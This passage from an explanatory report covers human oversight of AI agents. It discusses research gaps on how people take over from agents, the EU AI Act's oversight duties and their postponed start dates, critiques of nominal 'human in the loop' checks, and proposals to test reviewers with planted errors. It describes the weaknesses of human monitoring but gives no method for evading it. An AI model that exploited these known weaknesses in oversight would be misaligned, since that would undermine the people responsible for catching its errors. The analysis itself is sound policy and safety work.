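| Showing what automation is doing helps people supervise it | Interviews and damage reports support this, but not a controlled comparison |
| Taking over is harder after more automation | Not tested in these studies |
| Experiencing failures in training improves checking | Not tested in these studies |

The most serious gap is in research on how people take over from agents, because it concerns the conundrum directly. OpenAI counted interventions but did not measure how quickly people understood the problem or whether they solved it well. Researchers could ask some developers to approve each step an agent takes and others to approve only its plan. They could let the agent work for five minutes or two hours, stop it after a hidden error, and time how long the developers take to find and fix it. Researchers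 also need similar tests of automation bias and deskilling with people who use agents every day.

### The legal duty of human oversight

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classifies as high-risk, such as those that rank job applicants. Article 14 requires providers to design each system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

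These duties were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but the EU has postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists as high-risk, including recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other safety laws already cover, such as medical devices (National Law Review, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). An agent doesn't count as high-risk just because it acts by itself, so Article 14 will not cover most coding agents.

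Critics doubt that requiring human oversight makes people safer. Wilson and colleagues cite Ben Green, who argued in 2022 that such policies assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, without evidence that they can. The policies may then let government agencies adopt flawed algorithms and avoid accountability for the harm. Wilson and colleagues call it "humanwashing" when phrases like "human in the loop" are used misleadingly.

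A nominal human check can also remove legal protection. The EU's data protection law restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an organisation has an incentive to add a person who approves everything. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in 2023 by ruling that an automated credit score can itself count as such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

The person who was supposed to intervene may get the blame when something goes wrong. Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber over the fatal crash in Tempe, but the operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She was partly responsible, but Uber had left her alone with a monitoring job that people are known to do badly.

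Article 14 is better than the worst examples the critics cite, because it requires effective oversight and places duties on the system's designers as well as its users. But it sets no standard for what counts as effective. Regulators could ask organisations to plant errors and count how many their reviewers catch. If reviewers of job applications caught only 14 of 100 planted errors, roughly the rate among Anthropic's testers, the employer would have to give them fewer cases or better information, or stop presenting them as a safeguard.
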